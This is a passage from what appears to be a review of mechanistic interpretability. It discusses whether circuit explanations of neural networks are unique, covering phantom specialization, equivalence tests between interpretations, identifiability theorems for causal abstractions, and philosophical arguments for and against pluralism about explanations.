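Circuits extracted for different word-frequency bands have different edges but show no corresponding difference in what they compute, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization. Most of the structural variation is unrelated to word frequency, since repeated extractions for the same band differ almost as much as extractions for different bands. The added edges also help nearly as much on other bands as on their own. Someone who compared only the edges might therefore mistakenly conclude that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

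The paper describes the edges added in the gain test as those found in only one condition, but it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing. The gains in the table equal the whole difference between the common edges and the full circuits, so the test probably added all of a circuit's remaining edges. Many of these also belong to other bands' circuits, which makes it less surprising that they help in those bands.

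Other results support the same conclusion without this problem. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits. The common edges include most of the connections between heads that attend to the previous word and heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Earlier research had identified this arrangement as the standard copying mechanism. Circuits from different extractions for one band also did equally well on each other's test prompts.

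Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchanged the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models, almost exactly the same as for exchanges within a band. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they report the layer with the highest IIA, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the answer is largely determined, and an exchange would transfer it however the model had computed it.

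The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits for more common words got only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, circuits again worked well across frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

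To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a token from the prompt or look up an answer it had memorised. In six networks, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLP layers impaired only lookup. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

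This control shows that the method can separate rules that give different answers. Accuracy on another set of prompts measures only outputs, so the control doesn't show that the method can separate algorithms that give the same answers. Two circuits that compute XOR in different ways, for example, would transfer perfectly between any two sets of inputs. The claim that a single mechanism performs the copying task therefore depends on the kinds of heads in the common core as well as on the transfer results.

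Evaluation methods can also conceal how much circuits differ. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. In the largest Pythia model, this practice raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A search over whole heads, like that of He and colleagues, may therefore find only one circuit where a search over edges would find many.

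### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for whether two explanations amount to the same one. They call a circuit an implementation of an interpretation $A$ if $A$ is an abstraction of it, up to a small error, under some alignment in a permitted class $\Pi$. If $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ is the set of all implementations of $A$, two interpretations are equivalent up to $\varepsilon$ when

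$$d_{\mathrm H}\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\,\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)<\varepsilon.$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_{\mathrm H}$ is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the other set. It is small only if every implementation of each interpretation is close to some implementation of the other.

Two interpretations are equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other, so fitting one network in common isn't enough. For example, if each variable needs its own unit, the XOR algorithm with NAND and OR is equivalent to its relabelled version with AND and NOR, because the same networks implement both. An algorithm that needs two copies of OR is not equivalent to either, because some of those networks have only one copy. The criterion depends on $\Pi$, however. If $\Pi$ contains every invertible map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that nearly all interpretations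 of a task are equivalent.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate procedure called Congruity:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing components outside its circuit. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the hidden representations of one model into those of another.
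3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and count the number $s$ of comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer. The score is $1-|s/n-1|$.

If the two models have the same interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so $s/n$ is then about 1 and the score is close to 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, $s/n=2$ and the score is 0. If it is closer in 14 of the 20 comparisons from 10 rounds, the score is 0.6.

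The first test of the procedure used transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

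On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and design, and either difference could make their representations harder to match even if the algorithm were the same. The networks that check lists are a better test because the correct grouping was known and the networks for each algorithm varied in design.

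Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect similar representations to equivalent interpretations. In simplified form, one of them is

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+c,$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the Hausdorff distance above, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the representations, and $c$ collects several approximation errors. The term $\kappa_i$ is the largest distance between two implementations of $A_i$. A very abstract algorithm leaves many details open, so its implementations can be far apart. Similar representations then guarantee little about whether two such algorithms are equivalent.

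These experiments compare different models or different tasks. One could also treat two circuits in the same model as separate models, each keeping only its own circuit's edges, and compute their score. A high score would suggest that two circuits with little overlap do the same thing in different parts of the model. Making the variants would be harder than it seems, because the components outside one circuit may include most of the other.

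### Three edges that may do something else

One circuit in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* probably uses a different algorithm. The researchers searched the 11 common edges for the smallest circuit that still works and found one with three edges, which solves 86.7% of the name task by itself. The first edge carries the input to the first MLP layer, the second carries that layer's output to the value input of a head in layer 10, and the third carries the head's result to the output.

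An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it reads. In this circuit the queries and keys receive no input, so the head reads equally from all the tokens so far. The repeated name therefore counts twice in the result and the other name once. The circuit can find the right answer by making every name it reads less probable, because this lowers the repeated name's probability more. In Wang and colleagues' account, by contrast, some heads detect the repetition, and later heads attend to the other name and copy it.

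But the full model may not use this method, because in the full model the head does receive queries and keys and can read selectively. The three edges show what part of the network can do when everything else is zero. Finding out whether that part does the same in normal operation would require comparing its activations in the two settings.

The model may also lack good alternatives to these edges. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, which the researchers take to show that none is indispensable. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. With all three edges excluded, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. Within each group, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can produce it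 without using the repetition. These circuits may therefore solve an easier task.

Finding two circuits in different locations is therefore weak evidence that they implement different algorithms. Two circuits that share few edges are still incompatible explanations under Méloux and colleagues' definition, because they place the computation in different parts of the network. This makes it hard to defend the claim that particular edges are *the* circuit for a task. A claim about the algorithm is easier to defend, because these studies give no evidence that the two circuits in any low-overlap pair would respond differently to matching interventions on their variables.

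## Conditions under which an explanation is unique

Independent component analysis is a statistical method for recovering latent (unobserved) variables from data that mix them. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, and we observe only $x=g(z_1,z_2)$, where $g$ is an unknown invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the data can't determine $z_1$ and $z_2$ if $g$ may be nonlinear. We can transform each variable separately so that it has a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by, say, 45 degrees, and then reverse the transformations. Rotating two independent standard normal variables gives two independent standard normal variables, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, even though each new variable mixes both old ones. A different $g$ maps the new pair to exactly the same data. Recovering the latent variables therefore requires further assumptions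 or another kind of data.

The same is true of algorithms if the alignment map may be any invertible function. Several recent papers prove uniqueness under stronger assumptions, but for different problems. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) study how to recover an unknown algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts with an algorithm that already fits and studies which changes of coordinates keep it valid. *Contravariance Theory* compares two networks and doesn't involve a proposed algorithm.

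### Interventions on unknown groups of variables

Li and colleagues consider a causal model with latent variables, each of which depends on its parents and its own random noise. The observer sees pairs $x=g(z)$ and $\tilde x=g(\tilde z)$, where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the states of the latent variables before and after an intervention. The intervention gives a randomly chosen group of variables new random values that don't depend on the variables' parents. The noise in all other variables stays the same. The observer doesn't know which group was chosen.

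Brehmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that such pairs determine the whole model, up to the names of the variables and an invertible function of each. Their result requires that some interventions change each variable alone. Li and colleagues drop this requirement and calculate how much of the model remains identifiable.

Their calculation relies on the fact that an intervention can change only the variables in the group and those downstream of them. Their example has five variables. Variable 5 affects 3, variable 3 affects 4, and none of these three affects 1 or 2.

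| Group that the intervention hits | Variables that keep their values | Variables that can change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |

Variables 1 and 2 always share a column, and so do variables 3 and 4. Variable 5 is sometimes with one pair and sometimes with the other. The identifiable blocks are therefore {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. The theorem also identifies the graph of the blocks, which has an arrow from one block to another whenever a variable in the first affects a variable in the second. The block {1, 2} is identifiable even though no intervention targets it. One can always add superfluous variables to a model without changing the data, so the theorem's conclusion is that every model that fits the data refines the block model.

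A second theorem recovers some individual variables. The first two groups in the table leave the same variables unchanged, but only variable 3 belongs to both and so receives a fresh value in both cases. If variable 3 is a single real number, it is identifiable. The theorem doesn't establish how it relates to variable 4.

The first theorem guarantees little about the contents of a block. Its formal definition requires only that some function turn the distribution of the true block into that of the recovered block, and such a function exists for almost any two continuous distributions. The argument behind the theorem establishes more for the sets of variables that keep their values. The recovered variables in such a set must stay the same whenever the true ones do, whatever happens to the other variables, so they depend only on the true variables in that set.

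But a downstream block can absorb upstream variables. Suppose $a$ affects $b$, $b$ affects $c$, and each intervention targets either $a$ alone or $b$ alone. The blocks are $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. We can replace $c$ with $c+a$ and add an arrow from $a$ to this new variable. The resulting model produces the same pairs and has the same graph of blocks, but its second block now mixes in $a$.

Other results depend just as closely on the kind of intervention. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) considers data that are a linear function of $n$ latent variables. Intervening on $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ well-chosen groups of variables is enough if each intervention sets its variables to constants, which means 20 groups for 1,000 variables. If the interventions assign random values instead, the same number of groups may not even determine which variables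 are upstream of which. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that when the targets are entirely unknown, two models can fit the data equally well while attributing the interventions to different variables.

Li and colleagues mention that activation patching in a neural network could supply the pairs they need. The other assumptions are harder to meet. Every latent variable must be continuous and have its own source of noise, but the variable $E_1$ in the equality task is binary and fully determined by the inputs. The function $g$ must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so the latent variables together need as many dimensions as the layer. The theorem also assumes interventions on latent variables, whereas researchers patch units. In the AND network with rotated inputs, for example, patching one unit partly changes both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their new values depend on the old ones. Li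 and colleagues also leave open how to learn the model from data, apart from a toy example.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

If researchers can recover a block only as a whole, they don't know its internal coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues ask whether this matters for interventions on the block. They assume that an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a representation, with one block of coordinates for each variable, and that every intervention replaces complete blocks. They then apply an invertible function $T$ to the representation. The abstraction still holds if each variable can be computed from its own block in the new coordinates and if setting a block to a fixed value in the old coordinates also sets a block to a fixed value in the new ones.

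The handwritten equality network provides a harmless example. The block for $E_1$ consists of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $E_1=1$ if they are equal. We can re-express the block as $(h_1+h_2,\ h_1-h_2)$, so that $E_1=1$ if the second coordinate is 0. Setting the old block to $(1,0)$ means setting the new one to $(1,1)$, regardless of the values in the rest of the layer.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with two binary coordinates, each of which is a block by itself and encodes one variable of the algorithm. Let $\oplus$ be XOR and

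$$T(x_1,x_2)=(x_1\oplus x_2,\ x_2).$$

In the new coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$, the first variable is $x_1 = y_1\oplus y_2$, so computing it uses both blocks. The intervention that used to set $x_1$ to 0 now copies the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so it no longer sets either block to a constant. The network and the algorithm still agree if we translate every intervention this way, but the algorithm's variables are no longer stored in separate blocks.

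Translating between the standard equality algorithm and the disputed circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ is a change of this kind, because $E_2$ depends on both $D_1$ and $D_2$.

The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues describes all the harmless changes. A function $T$ preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if

$$T=\sigma\circ D,$$

where $D$ applies a separate invertible function to each block and $\sigma$ moves coordinates to new positions. After the move, one has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which block. The functions in $D$ may be as nonlinear as one likes.

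Any other $T$ breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with the blocks $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3,x_4\}$ and an algorithm whose variables are $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_3\oplus x_4$. If $T$ adds $x_3$ to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two additions cancel and the first variable still depends only on the first block. They conclude that this $T$ preserves the abstraction, but it preserves only the rule for reading the variable. Setting the old first block to $(0,0)$ sets the new one to $(x_3,x_3)$, which isn't a constant, so $T$ fails the other half of their requirement.

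If a recovered block contains $c+a$ in place of $c$, copying it from the source run into the base run can set $c$ to the wrong value. Suppose $c=2$ and $a=5$ on the source, and $a=1$ on the base. Copying the block puts $c+a=7$ into the base run. The later layers subtract the base's $a$ and get $c=6$, although the researcher meant to set $c$ to 2. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the change from $c$ to $c+a$ because this change mixes two blocks.

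In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues tested whether interventions carry over between separately trained models. They trained one reference autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) and ten others on synthetic data, but only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough for the test. After fitting a separate map for each block, they transferred edits from the reference model to these four. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 for edits in the reference model itself. The researchers had used labelled examples to identify which block encoded which concept, and their architecture matched the way they had generated the data.

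The theorem is hard to apply to a real network because it assumes that the blocks, the algorithm and an exact fit between them are given. It defines when two alignments count as the same, but researchers still have to find an alignment by other means.

### Neurons that depend on a single factor

Saulus and colleagues start without a proposed algorithm. They assume that earlier neurons influence later ones only through a small number of latent factors. Each factor computes a number from some neurons and passes it on to others. A description of only how the factors influence one another is a causal model with few variables, and they prove that this model is an abstraction of the network. A neuron may contribute to several factors, so this kind of abstraction is less restrictive than a constructive abstraction, in which each neuron belongs to at most one variable.

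The factors are unique if each one has two anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron that depends only on that factor. The equality network happens to have both. The table shows which units of its first hidden layer affect which units of its second.

| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ | $k_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
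| $h_3$ and $h_4$ | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two factors explain this pattern: $d=h_1+h_2$, which affects $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$, and $e=h_3+h_4$, which affects $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_4$. All four units of the first layer are in-anchors. The out-anchors are $k_3$ for $d$ and $k_4$ for $e$.

In general, an in-anchor's row in such a table copies its factor's outgoing connections. A neuron that feeds several factors has a row that contains all the entries of an anchor's row and more. One can therefore find the in-anchors by looking for rows that don't contain any smaller nonempty row, and the out-anchors by doing the same with columns. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has both kinds of anchor, the connections between neurons and factors are unique up to the order of the factors.

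Deleting $k_3$ and $k_4$ removes both out-anchors. Every remaining entry in the table is "yes", so a single factor is enough, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the difference $d-e$. The rival algorithm with $P$ and $Q$ has a perfect IIA in this reduced circuit. Thus $k_3$ and $k_4$, which seemed redundant on binary inputs, make the factors $d$ and $e$ identifiable.

The connections don't determine the values of the factors. A factor could store $d^3$ instead of $d$ if every later neuron first took the cube root, and no neuron would behave differently. The same works for any invertible function. Saulus and colleagues exclude most of these alternatives by assuming linear child mechanisms, meaning that each neuron is a linear function of the factors it depends on, plus a constant.

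The proof is short. Let $X$ be the out-anchor of a factor, and let $p$ stand for the values of the neurons that feed the factor. Suppose two models with the same connections predict the same behaviour for every neuron, and let $Z(p)$ and $\tilde Z(p)$ be the factor's value in each. Because $X$ depends on no other factor, both models describe it with a single term and a constant:

$$a\,Z(p)+b \;=\; X \;=\; \tilde a\,\tilde Z(p)+\tilde b\qquad\text{for every }p.$$

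(If there is noise, we hold it fixed at a value for which $X$ responds to the factor.) Since $X$ varies with $p$, neither $a$ nor $\tilde a$ can be 0. We can therefore solve for the second factor:

$$\tilde Z(p)=\frac{a}{\tilde a}\,Z(p)+\frac{b-\tilde b}{\tilde a}.$$

So the two versions of the factor differ only in scale and shift. The scale and shift are unique because $Z$ takes at least two values, and two points determine a line.

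In the equality network, $k_3=d$. If $k_3=2\tilde Z+1$ in a rival model, then $\tilde Z=(d-1)/2$. On binary inputs, the algorithm's own variable is $E_1=1-d$, so both variables are $d$ rescaled and shifted. The theorem assumes that all neurons are linear in the factors. The neurons $k_1$ and $k_2$ are not, but the proof uses this assumption only for the out-anchor.

Saulus and colleagues prove the same conclusion for factors that are weighted sums of the neurons feeding them. If two candidate factors were weighted sums in different directions, either could change while the other stayed fixed, so the out-anchor would have to ignore both. Under either assumption, uniqueness depends on linearity, as it does for linear alignment maps, so it is established only for networks that encode their variables linearly.

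Requiring anchors is also demanding. In a fully connected layer, every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, so every entry in the table is "yes" and the table can't have anchors for more than one factor. The researcher would have to ignore weak connections, and the result might depend on the threshold chosen. Saulus and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a few neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to many. Their theory also assumes that the researcher knows the number of factors.

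Their learning method searches for the connections and the factors together. On synthetic data with linear child mechanisms, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the setting. Randomly rotating the true or the recovered factors lowered it to between 0.58 and 0.70. The method therefore found coordinates close to the right ones, though less exactly than a uniqueness theorem might suggest. These results are for the best of 60 models per graph, chosen by how well they predicted new data.

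They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and searched the 96 hidden activations for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant divisors such as 5 and 7. Any network that solves the task must compute divisibility by 6, so that score is weak evidence about the algorithm. The evidence that the networks test divisibility by 3 separately is also fairly weak. Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may use some other strategy, and suggest that future work test the factors by using them to steer the network.

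### Minimal networks and hard tasks

*Contravariance Theory* takes its name from the idea that harder tasks have fewer different solutions. If that is right, two networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other even without constraints on their internal structure. The paper distinguishes two degrees of resemblance. Two layers are weakly aligned if an invertible linear map plus a constant turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling. Activations here are the weighted sums that units compute before applying ReLU or a similar function.

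The main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units in the earlier layer that affect the later one are strongly aligned. This is because ReLU has a bend at 0. Suppose two units in one network have the values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two units in the other have the values $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. These layers are weakly aligned. After ReLU, the first network's activations bend along the lines $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0$, and the second network's bend along $z_1=-z_2$ and $z_1=z_2$. A linear map can't move these bends, so if they all affect the next layer, the networks can't be weakly aligned there. Weak alignment at the next layer requires the bends that affect it to be in the same places in both networks.

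A unit counts as used if the inputs take it to both sides of its bend and it has an effect on the next layer. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used units with which a network of the same architecture can bring its loss on the task down to $\varepsilon$. This number serves as the measure of difficulty. For a layer with $d$ units in a network that solves the task this well,

$$\text{share of units with an exact match}\ \ge\ \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}.$$

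If the layer has 100 units and any network that solves the task must use at least 80, then at least 80 units have a counterpart in the other network. The other 20 may be different. Matching units may also be in a different order and on a different scale. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the theorem excludes units that are redundant because they duplicate or cancel one another. Other versions of the theorem cover approximate alignment.

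A second set of theorems extends the result to earlier layers. If two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer, so their units match. Weak alignment at the last layer requires that the two networks give the same answers and that a linear map relates the values that produce those answers.

XOR on binary inputs shows what can happen when the task is too easy. Both of these networks have two hidden units and give exactly the right output:

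$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The first network's hidden layer contains only the difference of the inputs, and the second's contains only their sum. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) have the same sum but different differences, while (0,0) and (1,1) have the same difference but different sums, so neither layer is a function of the other, linear or otherwise. The theory relies on knowing where each ReLU bends, and four isolated inputs are not enough to determine this. On real-valued inputs, the two networks compute different functions.

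Trained networks may also be far from minimal, so the theorems' assumptions may often fail. The parity networks of He and colleagues needed only some of their units to carry the parity, and Yavuz often found redundant groups of neurons in language models. It is also hard to check whether a task is difficult enough, because $m(\varepsilon)$ depends on every possible network of a given architecture, not only the one being studied.

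Where the theorems apply, they establish that a network is unique, but several algorithms may still fit it. If two networks match unit by unit, any algorithm that fits one also fits the corresponding part of the other, so the match does not help a researcher choose between algorithms. The theorems do give a reason to regard individual units as meaningful coordinates, but an algorithm's variables may still be spread across many units, as they were in the trained equality network.

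## Whether several valid explanations are a defect

The uniqueness theorems rely on assumptions that trained networks may not meet, such as anchors for every factor or a minimal network. Researchers will therefore often have several explanations that pass the same tests, and some philosophers of science would see nothing wrong with that. How much this matters depends first on how the explanations differ.

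### Four ways in which explanations differ

Each row of the table gives two explanations of a network that computes XOR.

| Difference | First explanation | Second explanation | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The variables are NAND and OR, and the output is 1 if both are 1 | The variables are AND and NOR, and the output is 1 if both are 0 | Nowhere |
| Detail | The network computes NAND and OR, then combines them | The network computes NAND and does the rest in one step | Nowhere |
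| Place | Unit $c_1$ holds the answer | Unit $c_2$ holds the answer | When someone switches off one of the units |
| Algorithm | The network subtracts the digits and checks that the result isn't 0 | The network adds the digits and checks that the total is 1 | When both inputs are ½ |

A difference in labels is harmless because setting NAND to 0 is the same intervention as setting AND to 1. A difference in detail is also harmless. Merging OR into the last step of the finer explanation gives the coarser one. The coarser explanation is still correct, though it may be incomplete for some purposes because it doesn't cover interventions on OR.

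Redundant copies are harmless only for some purposes. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ both compute XOR, and the network outputs 1 if $c_1+c_2>\tfrac12$. Either unit is enough if we delete the other, so there are two perfect circuits, and both correctly show what the network computes. But someone who believed that only $c_1$ computed XOR might switch it off to stop the network from ever outputting 1. The network would still output 1 on the input (0,1) because of $c_2$.

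The two algorithms in the last row contradict each other. For the input (½,½), the difference is 0 and the total is 1, so one algorithm predicts an output of 0 and the other an output of 1. Running the network on that input would rule out at least one of them.

Algorithms that fit the same network under different alignment maps are harder to classify. For example, in the disputed circuit for the equality task, $D_2$ holds the finished answer and nothing depends on $D_1$, but the standard algorithm with $E_1$ and $E_2$ also fits perfectly. Both descriptions are right about every intervention they cover because setting $D_1$ and setting $E_1$ are different physical changes, even though both variables record whether the first pair is equal. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues guarantees a great many such rivals. If they all fit perfectly, they can't contradict one another about the tested interventions,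 but they may still lead people to expect different things elsewhere.

### The pragmatist's case

On Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and what the question is depends on context, so the same fact can have more than one explanation. The question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the alternatives to that fact) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of answer counts. Suppose a network computes OR and NAND and outputs the AND of the two, and someone asks why it outputs 1 for (0,1). If they are comparing this input with (0,0), the answer is that OR is 1, since NAND is 1 for both inputs. If they are comparing it with (1,1), the answer is that NAND is 1, since OR is 1 for both.

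Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen for the position that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it serves its purpose, such as prediction, control or help with a decision. On this view, researchers should state the purpose and judge explanations by it. The emphasis on control comes more from interventionist philosophers such as James Woodward, whom Geiger, Harding and Icard follow. The position is most convincing when the purpose is narrow. Someone who wants a model to write fewer insults needs an intervention that reliably does this and little else. If two explanations both provide one, the person doesn't need to choose between them.

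Some practitioners are pragmatists for a different reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* both describe how the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, testable tasks that stand in for its real aims. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems in the time available. This argument about feasibility gives researchers a reason not to wait for the right mechanism, but it does not support the view that several mechanisms are equally right.

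### Levels of description and rival formulations

Pluralists hold that a complex system needs several explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a natural division of a network into parts that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. Its examples of this assumption are the phrases "the true, disentangled features" (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) and "carving neural networks at their joints" (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025).

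Their main argument is that other sciences manage without such a decomposition. Neuroscientists treat a neuron's firing as a single step when they explain a brain circuit, but as a mechanism involving the opening and closing of ion channels when they explain the neuron itself. Neither account is more real than the other, and the choice between them depends on the question. Similarly, researchers might need different decompositions to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises and detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

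This affects how one interprets feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. The number of features in an autoencoder's dictionary and how specific they are depend on the researcher's choices. This is a problem if there is one true dictionary, because researchers have no principled way to choose it. A pluralist can reply that the dictionaries resemble maps at different scales, but a smaller dictionary seems to leave some things out as well as describing others more coarsely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a study by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

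Levels of description also don't answer the challenge from Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network. Their own comparison with physics is more relevant. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but predict the same results. Consider a particle of mass $m$ at position $q$ with potential energy $V(q)$. The Lagrangian formulation uses position and velocity:

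$$L=\tfrac12 m\dot q^2-V(q),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot q}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ddot q=-V'(q).$$

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum $p$:

$$H=\frac{p^2}{2m}+V(q),\qquad \dot q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}=\frac pm,\qquad \dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=-V'(q).$$

Substituting $p=m\dot q$ into the last equation gives $m\ddot q=-V'(q)$ again, so no measurement of the particle's motion can distinguish the two formulations. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

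The analogy supports the pluralist only if rival algorithms are related in the same way. The translation $p=m\dot q$ works for every state of the particle and every potential of this kind, including untried ones. A translation between two algorithms may work only for the inputs used to construct it, as with the arbitrary numbering of inputs in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. The two algorithms may then agree on those inputs but differ on a new one.

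### The case for finding the right mechanism

Méloux and colleagues attribute the expectation of a single explanation partly to psychology. People prefer an explanation that unites scattered observations, and when several explanations conflict, they feel that they haven't understood. These tendencies don't justify the expectation.

The need for assurance is a better justification. Leo Gao's essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly on the grounds that mechanistic understanding helps most when hypotheses are hard to distinguish from the outside. This doesn't imply that there must be exactly one good description. But if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every available test, and explanations based on both also pass the internal tests, interpretability has failed to distinguish them where it was supposed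 to help.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice. Each image in its experiments contains three handwritten digits. If the first is below 5, the network has to report whether the left one of the other two is at least 5. Otherwise, it has to report this for the right one. In the training images, digits of at least 5 were close to red and smaller ones close to green. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to rely on colour, and when the researchers edited the colour or size of a single digit, the networks' answers were wrong 26% of the time.

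"The network reads shapes" and "the network reads colours" explain its answers to the original images equally well, and more images of that kind wouldn't show which is right. Someone who believed the first explanation would badly mispredict the network's answer to a green 9. Changing the colours in the images shows which explanation is right here, but only because the researchers knew that colour was worth changing.

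Disagreement can also matter to people who never see the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines explanations filed with a regulator. Its experiments vary seven defensible choices in the analysis and trace their effects on the regulatory statement. The resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, unlike those Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for rare and common words. A regulator who receives one such circuit can't assume that another competent analyst would have supported the same statement.

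### Which predictions someone needs

Prediction matters in all three positions, and this suggests a test. Let $Q$ be the set of inputs and interventions whose results a particular person needs to predict. Two explanations $A$ and $B$ pose a problem for that person if

$$A(q)\neq B(q)\quad\text{for some } q\in Q.$$

Relabelled explanations never meet this condition. The two accounts of the duplicated XOR unit meet it for someone who plans to switch off a unit, but not for someone who only wants to know what function the network computes. The subtraction and addition algorithms meet it for anyone who will use the network on inputs other than 0 and 1.

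If the person can try $q$ on the network, the disagreement is a reason to run another experiment, and having several candidate explanations is a normal stage of research. The disagreement becomes a serious defect when nobody can try $q$ in time, for example because $q$ is an input from a future user or concerns the network's behaviour after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a model that decides whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers may have studied it with prices in one currency, while a user enters Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An explanation helps only if its variables also take the right values for the new prices.

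People also seldom know in advance everything that belongs in $Q$. This is the best argument against a relaxed pragmatism, because the right mechanism would help with questions nobody has thought of yet. But the argument supports finding the right mechanism, which uniqueness doesn't guarantee, since even a unique match can be a parasite feature.

Two explanations might agree about everything, including untested cases, as the two descriptions of the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ nearly do. The standard algorithm leads people to a wrong prediction about what happens if $D_1$ gets stuck at 1, but it doesn't strictly imply that prediction. Its map defines $E_2$ in terms of both $D_1$ and $D_2$, so someone who worked through the map would predict this case correctly. But that person would be using the map to find out what the circuit does, and the algorithm would no longer save any work. Neither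 description is false, but the one with $D_1$ and $D_2$ is better because people can use it without such corrections.

### Using several criteria

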